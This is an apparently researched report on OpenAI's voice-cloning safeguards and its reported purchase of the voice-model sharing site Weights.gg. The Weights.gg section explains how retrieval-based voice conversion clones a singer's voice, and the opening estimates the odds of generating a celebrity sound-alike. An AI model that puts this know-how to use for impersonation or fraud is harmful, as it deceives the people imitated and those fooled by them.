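The speech laboratory compared Sky with about 600 actresses and found that roughly 2% of them were at least as close to it as Johansson was. If a generated voice had the same 2% chance of coming that close to a chosen celebrity, 100 attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one success. Listening to each voice for a minute would cost a total of $5. A detailed description should improve the odds, but they would be worse if the generated voices were all very similar to each other.

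Fooling someone's family or a bank takes a much closer match. If only one voice in 10,000 were good enough, the same 100 attempts would have about a 1% chance of producing one. Prompt-to-voice could therefore plausibly produce a voice that reminds people of a celebrity, but a fraudster trying to impersonate a private individual would do better with a recording of that person and almost any cloning program.

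### Watermarks, with a possible gap

OpenAI promised in 2024 to watermark everything Voice Engine produced. Its post *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) confirms that the model used an audio watermark. The post, published on 19 May 2026, also announced that OpenAI was adopting SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, starting with images. OpenAI extended SynthID to "supported audio" from ChatGPT and the API on 31 July.

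Custom Voices had by then been open to approved customers for more than seven months. OpenAI hasn't documented whether it watermarked the cloned audio during that time. It may have carried over the Voice Engine watermark, or the audio may have had none. OpenAI also doesn't define "supported audio" precisely enough to show whether all audio from cloned voices now carries SynthID.

The newer system's one clear advantage is that outsiders can use it. Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's verification page, and developers can run the same check through the API. OpenAI's guide to the service, *Content provenance*, gives a 60-second limit for audio and warns that some OpenAI content contains no supported signal. Compression or editing can also weaken a watermark. A positive result is good evidence that OpenAI's tools made a clip, but a negative one doesn't rule it out. The check won't identify the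 customer who made the clip, so a victim would still need OpenAI's help to find out.

### The 2024 terms and the present ones

The table compares the rules and safeguards OpenAI announced for Voice Engine with its public documentation and terms as of late 2026. "Not documented" means OpenAI hasn't published the measure but may still apply it in private contracts or inside its systems.

| 2024 term | Position in late 2026 | Status |
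|---|---|---|
| No impersonation without consent or legal right | OpenAI bans it for described voices and requires recorded consent for clones | Met |
| Explicit and informed consent from the speaker | Speaker reads a fixed sentence that omits the customer and the purpose | Explicit: met. Informed: not documented |
| No tools for individual users to create their own voices | Allowed for described voices; no public rule for recordings, but a limit of 20 | Changed for described voices; otherwise not documented |
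| Clear disclosure that the voice is AI-generated | Required for text-to-speech and described voices; live agents need not disclose it if it is obvious | Met, with a changed rule for live agents |
| Watermarked audio | SynthID in "supported audio" since 31 July 2026 | Met in part; coverage of clones not documented |
| Monitoring of use | Software checks live conversations and can stop them | Met |
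| Safeguard: check that the speaker is knowingly taking part | Consent recording compared with the sample | Met for clones; no speaker to check for described voices |
| Safeguard: no-go voice list | No mention in the guides or service terms | Not documented |

OpenAI reversed itself most clearly on individual users. In its prompt-to-voice guide, it expects developers to let them create voices, since the limit of 100 also applies when an application "creates voices for its customers". The risk is lower than with recordings because users supply a description instead of somebody's voice. Still, OpenAI now relies on developers to pass its rules on to people it has no direct contract with.

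OpenAI has built the speaker check it proposed and applies it even though Custom Voices is arguably not a "broad deployment". For recorded voices, the sales team also provides some of the protection of a no-go list, because an employee would presumably notice if a new customer wanted to clone a president. But the employee approves the customer before the customer creates any voices, and the guide describes no human review of each recording, so an approved customer could later submit a recording of a sound-alike.

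Prompt-to-voice is open to every API customer, with no consent check and no need to go through the sales team. If any of OpenAI's voice products counts as a broad deployment, this one does. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the no-go list should block voices "too similar to prominent figures", a description that fits voices made from text as well as those made from recordings. Customers are banned from requesting named people in their prompts, but a no-go list would apply to how the resulting voice sounds.

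Such a list would also do less harm here than in voice cloning, where a false match could prevent a real person from using their own voice. A voice generated from a description belongs to nobody, so if the software wrongly decided that one sounded too much like a senator, the customer could generate another for free.

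## Weights.gg and its library of cloned voices, 2023 to March 2026

Weights.gg was a San Francisco startup that ran a website and apps for making and sharing AI models. It had about six employees and had raised roughly $4 million in venture capital, according to The Decoder. It offered tens of thousands of voice models made by its users, including models of singers and politicians who had almost certainly not agreed to be cloned. By comparison, an approved OpenAI customer can keep at most 20 cloned voices, and every speaker has to record their consent.

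People often confuse Weights.gg with Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers. AI Directory's *Weights.gg shuts down* notes that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, agreed to buy Weights & Biases in March 2025 and had nothing to do with Weights.gg. Even MuseHub's *Replay*, a shop listing for Weights.gg's own desktop app, invites users to choose a voice from the library on "Weights & Biases".

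### How retrieval-based voice conversion works

Weights.gg described its users as a "community of creators sharing RVC and AI voice models" in a blurb preserved in the bookmark collection *Audio-to-audio*. RVC, or retrieval-based voice conversion, is a free program that makes a recording of one voice sound like another. *Intro to Modern Voice Conversion AI*, a hobbyist's blog post, dates the breakthrough in this kind of software to 2023, when anyone with a recent graphics card became able to train voice models at home.

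RVC separates what someone sings from the voice they sing it in. A network called a content encoder turns the recording into lists of 768 numbers that describe the sounds at each moment while capturing as little as possible about the singer. Another network estimates the pitch. Neither depends on the target's voice, so everyone can use the same two files. In Hugging Face's *voiceclonnx*, a repackaged version of the software, the files take up about 700 megabytes in total, or 185 when compressed, small enough for an ordinary laptop.

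The voice model is a separate file that somebody has to train on recordings of the target. A fan who wants a model of Taylor Swift's voice, for example, collects clean recordings of her singing. The software extracts their features and pitch, then trains a network to rebuild the recordings from them. The features leave out most of what makes the voice hers, so the network has to learn to supply it. When the fan later gives the network the features of somebody else's singing, it produces that singing in Swift's voice.

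The encoder never removes the original singer completely, and the retrieval step helps to cover what remains. During training, the software stores the features of Swift's recordings in an index. When the fan converts a new song, it finds the stored features most like those at each moment of the new performance, averages them, and mixes the result with the new performance's own features:

mixed = α × retrieved + (1 − α) × original

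The user sets α between 0 and 1. If one of the 768 numbers is 0.2 in the new performance and 0.6 in the closest matches from Swift, an α of 0.75 gives a mixed value of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. A higher α usually brings the sound closer to Swift's voice, but it can garble the words if her recordings contain nothing similar.

The user can also shift the pitch, which a man using Swift's voice would probably need to do. Raising a note by n semitones multiplies its frequency by 2^(n/12), so a shift of 12 semitones, or one octave, turns 110 hertz into 220. The network then generates the new audio.

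Feffer, Lipton and Donahue estimate in *DeepDrake ft. BTS-GAN and TayloRVC*, a 2023 study of musical deepfakes, that modelling one singer's voice takes only minutes of recordings and ordinary hardware. A system that generates complete music needs thousands of hours of recordings and specialised machines.

Consent is harder to check than in zero-shot cloning because anyone who downloads the finished file can use Swift's voice without a recording of her. Unless a site requires more, it receives only a large set of numbers and a name typed by the uploader, so it has no voice sample to compare with a consent recording. The speaker may not know the file exists.

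### AI Hub and the record industry

The best-known place to trade these files in 2023 was AI Hub, a server on the chat service Discord. Feffer and colleagues recorded every post in its voice-models channel from the server's launch to 31 May 2023. That day, they also downloaded the details of every voice model on Uberduck, a company website that required less technical skill to use.

They found models of nearly 400 musical artists on AI Hub and more than 50 on Uberduck. AI Hub's members posted over 100 models a week during the first four weeks of May. Michael Jackson had the most models, with ten, followed by the rapper Juice WRLD with seven. Some artists had several because users tried different training methods or wanted the artist's voice from a particular period, such as early or recent Britney Spears.

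The artists ranged from Weird Al Yankovic to members of Korean pop groups, but very popular Black American men were the most common targets on both sites. Feffer and colleagues worry that people of other backgrounds who use these models to perform could be engaging in digital blackface. They also question whether it is right to imitate the dead, and warn that the models could further weaken musicians' control over their own music.

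They call the study preliminary. It counts models rather than the songs people made with them, and one model can produce any number of songs. They noticed that AI Hub's channels for sharing covers and original tracks each seemed to get hundreds of messages a day.

TorrentFreak's *Popular “AI Hub” Discord Taken Down Following Copyright Complaints* reports that the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, obtained a subpoena that year to identify members of the server who had allegedly shared infringing material. The RIAA also asked Discord to close the server, which then had just over 80,000 members. Discord left it open, and by the start of October it had about 500,000, as Willison noted in *2nd October 2023* (2023).

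Discord removed AI Hub that month. TorrentFreak thought repeated copyright complaints were the likely reason but could not confirm this or whether the RIAA was involved. The organisers of a replacement server claimed that someone had edited old posts to add links to copyrighted material. They had no connection with the original server, so they may have been guessing.

AI Hub's rules banned copyrighted material, but some members shared the collections of commercial songs they had used to train voice models. Sharing the songs was much easier to challenge under copyright law than sharing the models. American copyright law protects a recording of a song but not the sound of the singer's voice, and no court had decided whether a model trained on such recordings infringes copyright. A site that hosted only the finished models might avoid the kind of complaint that had probably shut down AI Hub.

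Closing the server did little to stop people sharing voice models. A new AI Hub server, created on 4 October 2023, has since grown to about 535,000 members, according to Discord Hunt, a server directory. AI Search's *Where To Find AI Voice Models for Free*, with screenshots dated 20 October, recommended four alternatives to the original server: the model-hosting site Hugging Face, a searchable table of links, a shared spreadsheet with backup links, and Weights.gg. The article claimed that together they had most, if not all, of AI Hub's models.

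This is the only documented connection between AI Hub and Weights.gg. It suggests that some people used both and that many files from AI Hub ended up on Weights.gg. There is no evidence that the same people ran both.

### The company and its apps

Weights.gg was therefore running by October 2023, so AI Directory's launch date of "around 2024" is too late. Fundbat's *JonLuca DeCaro*, an entry in a startup directory, dates the founding to 2023 and names DeCaro as co-founder and chief executive. It describes him as a former engineer at Citadel, Pinterest, Google and Apple. The entry cites no specific source and names no other founder, so the details about DeCaro are less certain than the year.

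AI Search liked the site because it was easier to browse than its rivals. The site showed a picture of each person or character, along with likes and comments, so users could see which of several models was the most popular. They needed an account to download anything. The site later ranked its top users, which presumably encouraged people to upload voices that others wanted.

The company also made Replay, a free desktop app for Windows and Mac. *Replay uses AI to cover your favorite songs* (Rocky, 2024) described how the app worked in January 2024. The user imported a song or pasted a YouTube link, then chose a voice. Replay separated the singing from the instruments, converted it to that voice, and kept the original backing track. A later version could blend several voices in one song.

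Replay did this "entirely on device", as the company advertised. This meant the company didn't have to pay for the computing and users had more privacy, but it left the company without most of the controls that a hosted service has.

A phone app followed on 14 April 2024. MWM's *Weights*, which reproduces the App Store listing, lists the publisher as Paulson Court Inc., probably Weights.gg's legal name or an affiliate. Users could import audio from YouTube, record themselves or type text for a voice to speak. MWM also advertises that the app can clone voices without a powerful computer, which suggests that Weights.gg ran the app's models on its own servers. If so, it would have had much more control over the app than over Replay.

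By October 2024 the company wanted to offer more than voices. On its hiring page, it called itself "the AI inspiration platform" and sought engineers to join a small team in person in San Francisco (Weights, 2024). Its Discord server offered images, videos and music. But the phone app was still called "Weights: AI Voice Covers", so voices probably remained the main attraction.

The hiring page still used the address weights.gg. The App Store listing links to a privacy policy and terms of service at weights.com. By March 2026 users were calling the company Weights.com, so it seems to have adopted the new address sometime after the hiring page was written. News reports about the sale still used the older name.

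Its size is hard to pin down because the available figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "Millions of people" | People using Weights, October 2024 | The company's hiring page |
| 5 million | "Creators" | Fundbat, which cites no specific source |
| More than 275,000 | Downloads of the phone app | MWM |
| 39,174 | Members of the company's Discord server | Discord |
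| More than 35,000 | Shared voice models | AI Search, undated |

These numbers could all be right. In 2023, people had to create an account to get even one file, so a total of several million could include many who came only once. The Discord figure is probably closer to the number of committed users, though many regular users would have had no reason to join the server.

The number of models is the most useful figure for judging the company's safeguards. At AI Hub's pace of about 100 a week in May 2023, collecting 35,000 would have taken almost seven years. (The comparison is rough, since Feffer and colleagues counted only models of musicians and Weights.gg also had fictional characters.)

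### Whose voices, and under what rules

The celebrity models have received the most attention. Besides Swift, Samuel L. Jackson and Donald Trump, the library included models of Kanye West and members of the Korean group Blackpink, according to *OpenAI quietly acquires voice cloning startup Weights.gg amid rising synthetic media controversies*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI quietly acquires AI voice cloning startup Weights.gg* adds Joe Biden, Bugs Bunny and Daffy Duck. Both articles appeared after the site closed, and neither gives the proportion of models that copied real people or the number that copied private individuals.

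Most people probably used these voices for jokes and covers, as the company advertised. But a model that works for singing usually works for speech too. With the Biden model, a person could have made a recording like the New Hampshire robocall by reading the script aloud and imitating Biden's pauses and emphasis.

Weights.gg had terms of service, and its phone app was also covered by Apple's standard licence for apps of every kind. Reports about the company don't describe what its own terms required of users who uploaded someone else's voice, or how the person whose voice was copied could get the model removed. The company may have had reasonable rules and enforced them badly, or relied on people to complain.

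The library is better evidence of what the company tolerated. Swift and Jackson have both opposed AI cloning of their voices, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Adds Voice AI Startup Weights.gg to Its Stable*, and Swift has applied to register her voice and likeness as trademarks. It is very unlikely that either agreed to a free model that anyone could download. The company also did more than host the voices, since Replay's listing on MuseHub advertised voices "from legendary singers to famous fictional characters".

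A team of six could not have examined every file closely. At five minutes each, 35,000 models would have taken one person about 2,900 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. But the company could easily have found famous people's voices by searching for names such as "Taylor Swift", because uploaders had to label voices by name for users to find them.

Such a search avoids the problem Kato found in matching clones to speakers by sound. Determined users would have switched to nicknames and misspellings, but these would also have made the models harder for casual users to find. Even a very small company could therefore have kept a basic no-go list. If Weights.gg had one, it didn't include some of the most famous people in the world.

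### The closure

In March 2026 Weights.gg announced that it was shutting down. According to AudioCleaner AI, a competitor that used the news to promote ten alternatives, all Weights.gg services would go offline after 31 March and users would lose access to their content. Weights.gg posted a farewell on its site on 1 April.

The reason is disputed, and the evidence for each account is poor. In a post recommending AudioCleaner AI to former Weights.gg users, Hayes wrote that the company had blamed a lack of profit. AI Directory instead cites legal risk and the difficulty of moderating so many uploads, apparently based on a YouTube video called "End Of An Era: Goodbye, Weights.gg".

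Legal pressure is a plausible reason for Weights.gg's closure. The record industry had already pursued AI Hub's members, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act covered people who distributed software mainly meant for copying voices without permission. But neither Biometric Update nor PYMNTS mentions a lawsuit or takedown demand against Weights.gg, and a company can operate for years despite the risk of being sued.

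The sale to OpenAI is enough to explain the closure, because the six people who ran the site went to work there. Money or legal worries may also have made the founders more willing to sell. A free service with millions of users and $4 million in funding would eventually have needed more income, and investors may have been wary of a business whose main attraction was other people's voices.

Some users hoped the announcement was a joke. A petition of 24 March, *Demand Weights.com create a backup app and website!*, noted that the company had played April Fools' pranks before. The petition got 21 signatures toward a goal of 1,000 and wrongly described Weights.com as a fitness service for tracking workouts, so it is not a reliable guide to what most users thought.

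Hayes complained of losing half-finished remixes and several trained voice models. Users who had saved their models on their own computers would have lost much less. Replay also ran its conversions on the user's computer, so an installed copy could presumably still convert a song's vocals to Taylor Swift's voice after the website had gone, unless the app needed to contact the company's servers.

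## The purchase of Weights.gg and how it fits OpenAI's stated policy

On 15 May 2026, about six weeks after Weights.gg said goodbye to its users, Mike Isaac of The New York Times reported that OpenAI had bought the company, citing two people he did not name. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced the purchase, so almost everything the public knows about the deal comes from those two people.

### What the two sources described

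OpenAI bought Weights.gg earlier in 2026 and got its small staff and intellectual property, according to PYMNTS. GMT8 Press reported in *OpenAI has acquired the AI voice cloning tool company weights.gg* (2026), a summary from the day after Isaac's story, that OpenAI took all of the intellectual property. The price is still secret. The employees now work in different parts of OpenAI.

The two sources also described OpenAI's plans. PYMNTS and Biometric Update report that OpenAI is "unlikely" to release a product like the one Weights.gg offered, while The Decoder reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to. These reports reflect what the two sources believed in May 2026, and OpenAI itself has promised nothing. By early December, it had not released an app where people share clones of other people's voices.

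In a post about his story, Isaac added that the technology and talent would go into OpenAI's existing voice work, but he didn't name a product. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI was already helping outside developers build live translation and spoken commands for AI agents, and that OpenAI's plans for the Weights.gg team and technology are unclear.

Several outlets covered the purchase, but they all repeated Isaac's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. Some also introduced mistakes. For example, GMT8 Press wrote that OpenAI had decided in 2024 not to disclose its voice technology, but OpenAI had described the technology in a blog post and held back its release.

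OpenAI very probably bought Weights.gg. A reporter at a major newspaper had two sources for the purchase, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have denied it in the almost seven months since. The closure of Weights.gg in March is independent evidence that something had happened to the company, but not that OpenAI was the buyer.

### What is still unknown

The date of the deal is missing, and it would help explain why the site closed. "Earlier this year" could mean any time from January to the middle of May. If OpenAI agreed to buy the company before March, it probably wanted the site closed or at least accepted that it would close. If the deal came after 1 April, OpenAI bought what remained of a business that was already shutting down. Weights.gg gave its users a few weeks' notice at most, which would fit either a team with new jobs to start or one that had run out of money.

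The legal form of the deal is also unclear. A buyer can take over a whole company, including its debts, contracts and stored data, or it can buy selected assets and hire the staff separately. "Staff and intellectual property" sounds more like the second arrangement, but the phrase comes from two people's summary of the contract and may not reflect its exact terms. If OpenAI bought the whole company and Swift later sued over the model of her voice, she would be suing an OpenAI subsidiary. In an asset purchase, most old liabilities usually stay with the seller.

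It is also unclear what intellectual property OpenAI bought. Weights.gg's users made their voice models with retrieval-based voice conversion, which is free software, so the company did not own the central technique. It could sell its own code, including Replay, the phone app and the systems that stored and served tens of thousands of models. It could also sell whatever rights its terms of service gave it over files users had uploaded, but nobody has reported what those rights were.

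This leaves open what happened to the voice models. Users lost access to their content after 31 March, but that does not mean the content was deleted. Weights.gg may never have had many of the recordings, because Replay converted songs on users' own computers, but it certainly had the models they shared.

Ordinary users have an interest in those files too, not just celebrities. Some presumably trained models of their own voices to sing covers, and they agreed to the terms of a small remixing site. OpenAI requires the speaker's recorded consent before a customer can clone a voice. If it now holds the Weights.gg models, it has copies of many voices whose owners never gave that consent. OpenAI hasn't publicly committed to leaving the models unused, though there is no evidence that it has used them.

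When OpenAI brought GPT-Live-1 to its API in September 2026, it advertised a wider choice of voices, accents and dialects. The announcement was credited only to "OpenAI" and did not mention Weights.gg, so an outsider can't tell whether any of the six worked on GPT-Live-1.

A stock-market filing might eventually include more about the purchase. OpenAI said on 8 June that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). American rules require a company that files confidentially to publish the document at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. But Weights.gg may be too small to be mentioned. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts OpenAI's target valuation at $1.25 trillion. Even a price of $100 million for the startup,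 which seems far too high, would be 0.008% of that.

### Whether OpenAI's position was "unchanged"

PYMNTS writes that OpenAI had kept working on voice AI "even as its position from two years ago has not changed", and GMT8 Press makes the same point. Neither quotes anyone from OpenAI. The claim that the policy is unchanged could have come from the company, from the two sources or from Isaac's own reading of the 2024 post.

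The claim is accurate if OpenAI's position was that the general public could not clone voices with its tools. In May 2026, neither ChatGPT users nor developers with only an API account could do so. In *TTS API for Custom Voices*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from March 2026 or earlier, a developer who wants the feature asks how to reach the sales team. The thread gives "an Enterprise-level partnership with OpenAI" as a condition.

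When newspapers wrote that OpenAI's position had not changed, the company had been offering Custom Voices to approved businesses for about five months. The newspapers' claim is therefore wrong if the position was that only a few testers could supply a voice, which was still roughly true in March 2025, as The Decoder reported at the time. OpenAI had also at least partly answered its own 2024 question of whether to deploy the technology at scale.

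OpenAI still kept voice cloning from the general public but had begun selling it to businesses. It therefore had a product on the market that six people with experience of cloned voices could help improve. An account that leaves out the business sales makes the purchase look puzzling and a little sinister, as if OpenAI had bought a cloning startup while withholding all of its own cloning technology.

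(OpenAI released prompt-to-voice to all API customers only in October, after Isaac's story, so that doesn't make the story wrong.)

### Withholding a release while continuing the research

OpenAI's reasons for buying Weights.gg don't determine whether the purchase fits its policy, because a company can hire people for ordinary reasons and still act against its own principles.

The purchase arguably fits OpenAI's stated policy because the company limited the release of Voice Engine but never promised to stop research or hiring. In its June 2024 post, OpenAI described even the API with six preset voices, which any developer could use, as "another limited release". The company evidently thought caution applied to how it released a model, and on that view it could develop better models and buy startups without contradicting itself.

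The purchase might have helped with the safeguards. OpenAI needs people who understand voice cloning to build a consent check or a no-go voice list, and the staff of Weights.gg had spent more than two years seeing which voices ordinary people copy without restrictions.

This defence is weak because a policy that restricted only releases could never conflict with a purchase. OpenAI could have bought a company that sold cloned voices to telephone scammers, shut down the service, kept the engineers and still complied with the policy. OpenAI broke no promise by buying Weights.gg, but it had also given reasons for its caution, mainly that people could use cloned voices to impersonate others without their agreement. Those reasons are relevant to which businesses it should buy as well as to what it releases.

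Research also soon leads to release, because releasing the technology becomes more tempting as it improves. OpenAI tested custom voices with partners in 2023 and was offering them to customers two years later.

Evidence about what the six employees now do would greatly strengthen the defence if it showed them working on consent checks, on detecting cloned speech or on preset voices from hired actors. Such work would fit the 2024 policy in spirit as well as in wording. The defence would also be stronger if OpenAI kept requiring approval and recorded consent for every voice cloned from a recording. A consumer app that let anyone upload a clip of anyone else would seriously weaken it.

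### Paying for a business built partly on copied voices

Critics can point out that OpenAI bought a company that had done what its consent rule barred Voice Engine's test partners from doing. Weights.gg had offered the public a free clone of Taylor Swift's voice. If HeyGen or Lifespan had done the same, it would have broken the rule and presumably lost its access to Voice Engine.

Much of the objection is about money. Celebrity voices helped Weights.gg attract users, and its founders and investors were presumably paid in the sale, but as far as anyone knows, the people whose voices it copied got nothing. Another founder could reasonably conclude that it is profitable to build an audience first and deal with consent later, because a large AI company may buy the team anyway.

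The purchase also fits poorly with what OpenAI was telling Hollywood. OpenAI bought Weights.gg within seven months of its joint statement with Bryan Cranston and the actors' union about protecting performers. Weights.gg would also have been an obvious target under the NO FAKES Act, which OpenAI endorsed. A revised version of the bill reached Congress five days after Isaac's story. In that story, Isaac brought up OpenAI's history of copyright trouble, including Sora, according to PYMNTS.

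OpenAI's best defense is that the copying on Weights.gg has stopped. The site once gave away tens of thousands of voice models and no longer offers any. A different buyer might have kept the library open and run advertisements on it. The 2024 rules also covered the use of OpenAI's model, while Weights.gg users made their clones with free software unconnected to OpenAI. And hiring someone doesn't imply approval of everything their last employer did.

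This answer is fairly convincing on the hiring but less so on the intellectual property. How seriously the purchase conflicts with OpenAI's policy depends mostly on what the company did with the voice models. If it kept them and trained its own systems on them, it used voices without the consent it had demanded from its partners. The conflict is smaller if it deleted them, because it then bought only people and code, and the critics' remaining objection is that the purchase rewarded bad behaviour.

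A collection of celebrity voice clones would be very useful for building a no-go voice list, because engineers could generate as many imitations of Taylor Swift as they needed to test whether their filter caught them. But OpenAI would then be using a clone Swift had never allowed to protect her from cloning. Some performers might accept that and others would be furious. OpenAI's 2024 posts don't address this use.

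Keeping the files could carry legal risk too. Biometric Update reports that journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued several companies under Illinois's biometric privacy law the week before its article on the purchase. They alleged that the companies had trained voice systems on voiceprints taken from online recordings without consent. The article names nine defendants, including Google, Apple and ElevenLabs, but not OpenAI. The law also forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from a person's biometric identifiers. If a court decided that a voice model is a voiceprint, which is far from certain, selling a library of them could itself be a violation.

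The purchase agreement would be the critics' best evidence if it listed the voice models among the assets. Records showing that OpenAI trained on the models would be worse for the company. The critics would have much less to complain about if the models were shown to have been deleted before the deal closed.

### Clearing away a liability before a stock listing

The news site Implicator suggested another explanation, that the deal removed a troublesome library before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

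Weights.gg closed about ten weeks before OpenAI announced its confidential filing, which fits the company's preparations to go public. OpenAI originally aimed to list in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 and had already hired bankers and lawyers, according to another New York Times report cited by The Decoder. A company preparing to list has to tell investors about its main legal risks, and OpenAI already had a poor record with performers. It would not have wanted to acquire a working library of unlicensed celebrity voices along with Weights.gg.

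This is a reasonable explanation of why the site might have had to close, but a much weaker explanation of why OpenAI bought the company. Before the purchase, the legal risk from the library fell on others, and a company worried about lawsuits could have avoided that risk by not buying Weights.gg.

The closure also didn't remove much, since people could keep using the models they had downloaded. If OpenAI had wanted credit in Hollywood for taking down a library of stolen voices, it would surely have publicized the closure there. It kept quiet, and the public learned of the deal from a newspaper story that named OpenAI in connection with those voices.

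Weights.gg closed before news of the purchase came out, but not necessarily before the deal, and OpenAI may have made the closure a condition of the sale. This weakens the common objection that OpenAI had nothing left to remove because the site had already closed.

The listing has since been delayed. The Decoder attributes the delay to unsettled technology markets and the weak performance of SpaceX's shares after its own listing, and adds that OpenAI was making heavy losses while ChatGPT's user numbers had stalled. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By December it was aiming for the first half of that year and seeking to raise no more than $20 billion, down from $30 billion in September, EconoTimes reports. None of these problems involves cloned voices, and a lawsuit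 over one small website would have been minor by comparison.

OpenAI also had a simpler commercial reason to drop the library. Kitson reports that Brockman said most of the company's revenue comes from business customers. A bank considering a custom voice for its helpline won't be reassured to learn that its supplier also runs a site where users can generate songs in Donald Trump's voice. OpenAI would probably have closed the library even without the prospect of a stock market listing.

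Messages or contract terms showing that OpenAI insisted on the closure would support part of Implicator's explanation, especially if the request came from the lawyers preparing the listing. To support all of it, the messages or terms would have to show that OpenAI wanted the library gone before it wanted the team.

### An ordinary hire of six people

Large technology companies often buy a small startup mainly to employ its staff, which the industry calls an acqui-hire. The reported facts fit this pattern well, since the product closed, the staff joined different groups, and the sources expected nothing similar to replace it. OpenAI also gave up most of what made the business valuable, including its users, library and name, which suggests that it wasn't buying Weights.gg for the business.

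Buying the intellectual property is consistent with this explanation, since a buyer usually takes it along with the staff, partly to prevent later complaints that the engineers brought their old employer's code with them. OpenAI also had little need for the underlying voice-cloning method because it already had Voice Engine.

Weights.gg looks like a minor purchase next to others OpenAI made in 2026, some of which were much bigger. OpenAI reportedly paid more than $300 million for the camera startup Glass Imaging to help its hardware plans (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Reportedly Buys Camera Startup Glass Imaging*). It also bought TBPN, a daily talk show about technology.

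A sceptic would reply that OpenAI could have found six good engineers almost anywhere, and that these six were unusual because they had run a popular voice-cloning service. According to Isaac's post, the technology as well as the talent is going into OpenAI's voice work, which a simple hire wouldn't require. The term "acqui-hire" also describes only how a deal is structured, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have paid this particular company.

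OpenAI's silence about the Weights.gg purchase is not necessarily suspicious, since companies often hire small teams without announcing it. OpenAI did announce the TBPN purchase on its own website, but TBPN is a talk show with a large audience, and its change of owner would have been hard to keep secret. News of the Glass Imaging purchase also seems to have come out through the press, even though that company had no library of celebrity voices that might have embarrassed OpenAI.

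Some invented numbers show how little the silence proves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI saw the purchase as an embarrassment to hide. Suppose also that companies keep quiet about 90% of embarrassing purchases and 70% of ordinary small ones. Then

P(embarrassing | quiet) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 0.24

so the silence raises the chance only from 20% to about 24%. It would mean much more if OpenAI normally announced every small purchase, but Glass Imaging suggests that it doesn't.

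OpenAI most likely bought Weights.gg simply to hire its employees, and knowing the price would help test that explanation. If OpenAI paid about $4 million, just enough to return what investors had put in, the price per employee would be roughly $670,000, which is plausible for hiring experienced engineers. If it paid $60 million, or $10 million per employee, it was more likely buying something else as well, although a few AI researchers are paid that much.

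The employees' later work would be better evidence of OpenAI's motive than the price. If all six had joined the people who build Custom Voices, OpenAI would appear to have bought the startup for their knowledge of cloning. The two sources put them in different groups, which suggests a general hire, but Isaac's post about existing voice work suggests the opposite. Both could be right if several groups at OpenAI now work on voice, which seems likely because the company has put voice into ChatGPT, its API and its telephone agents.
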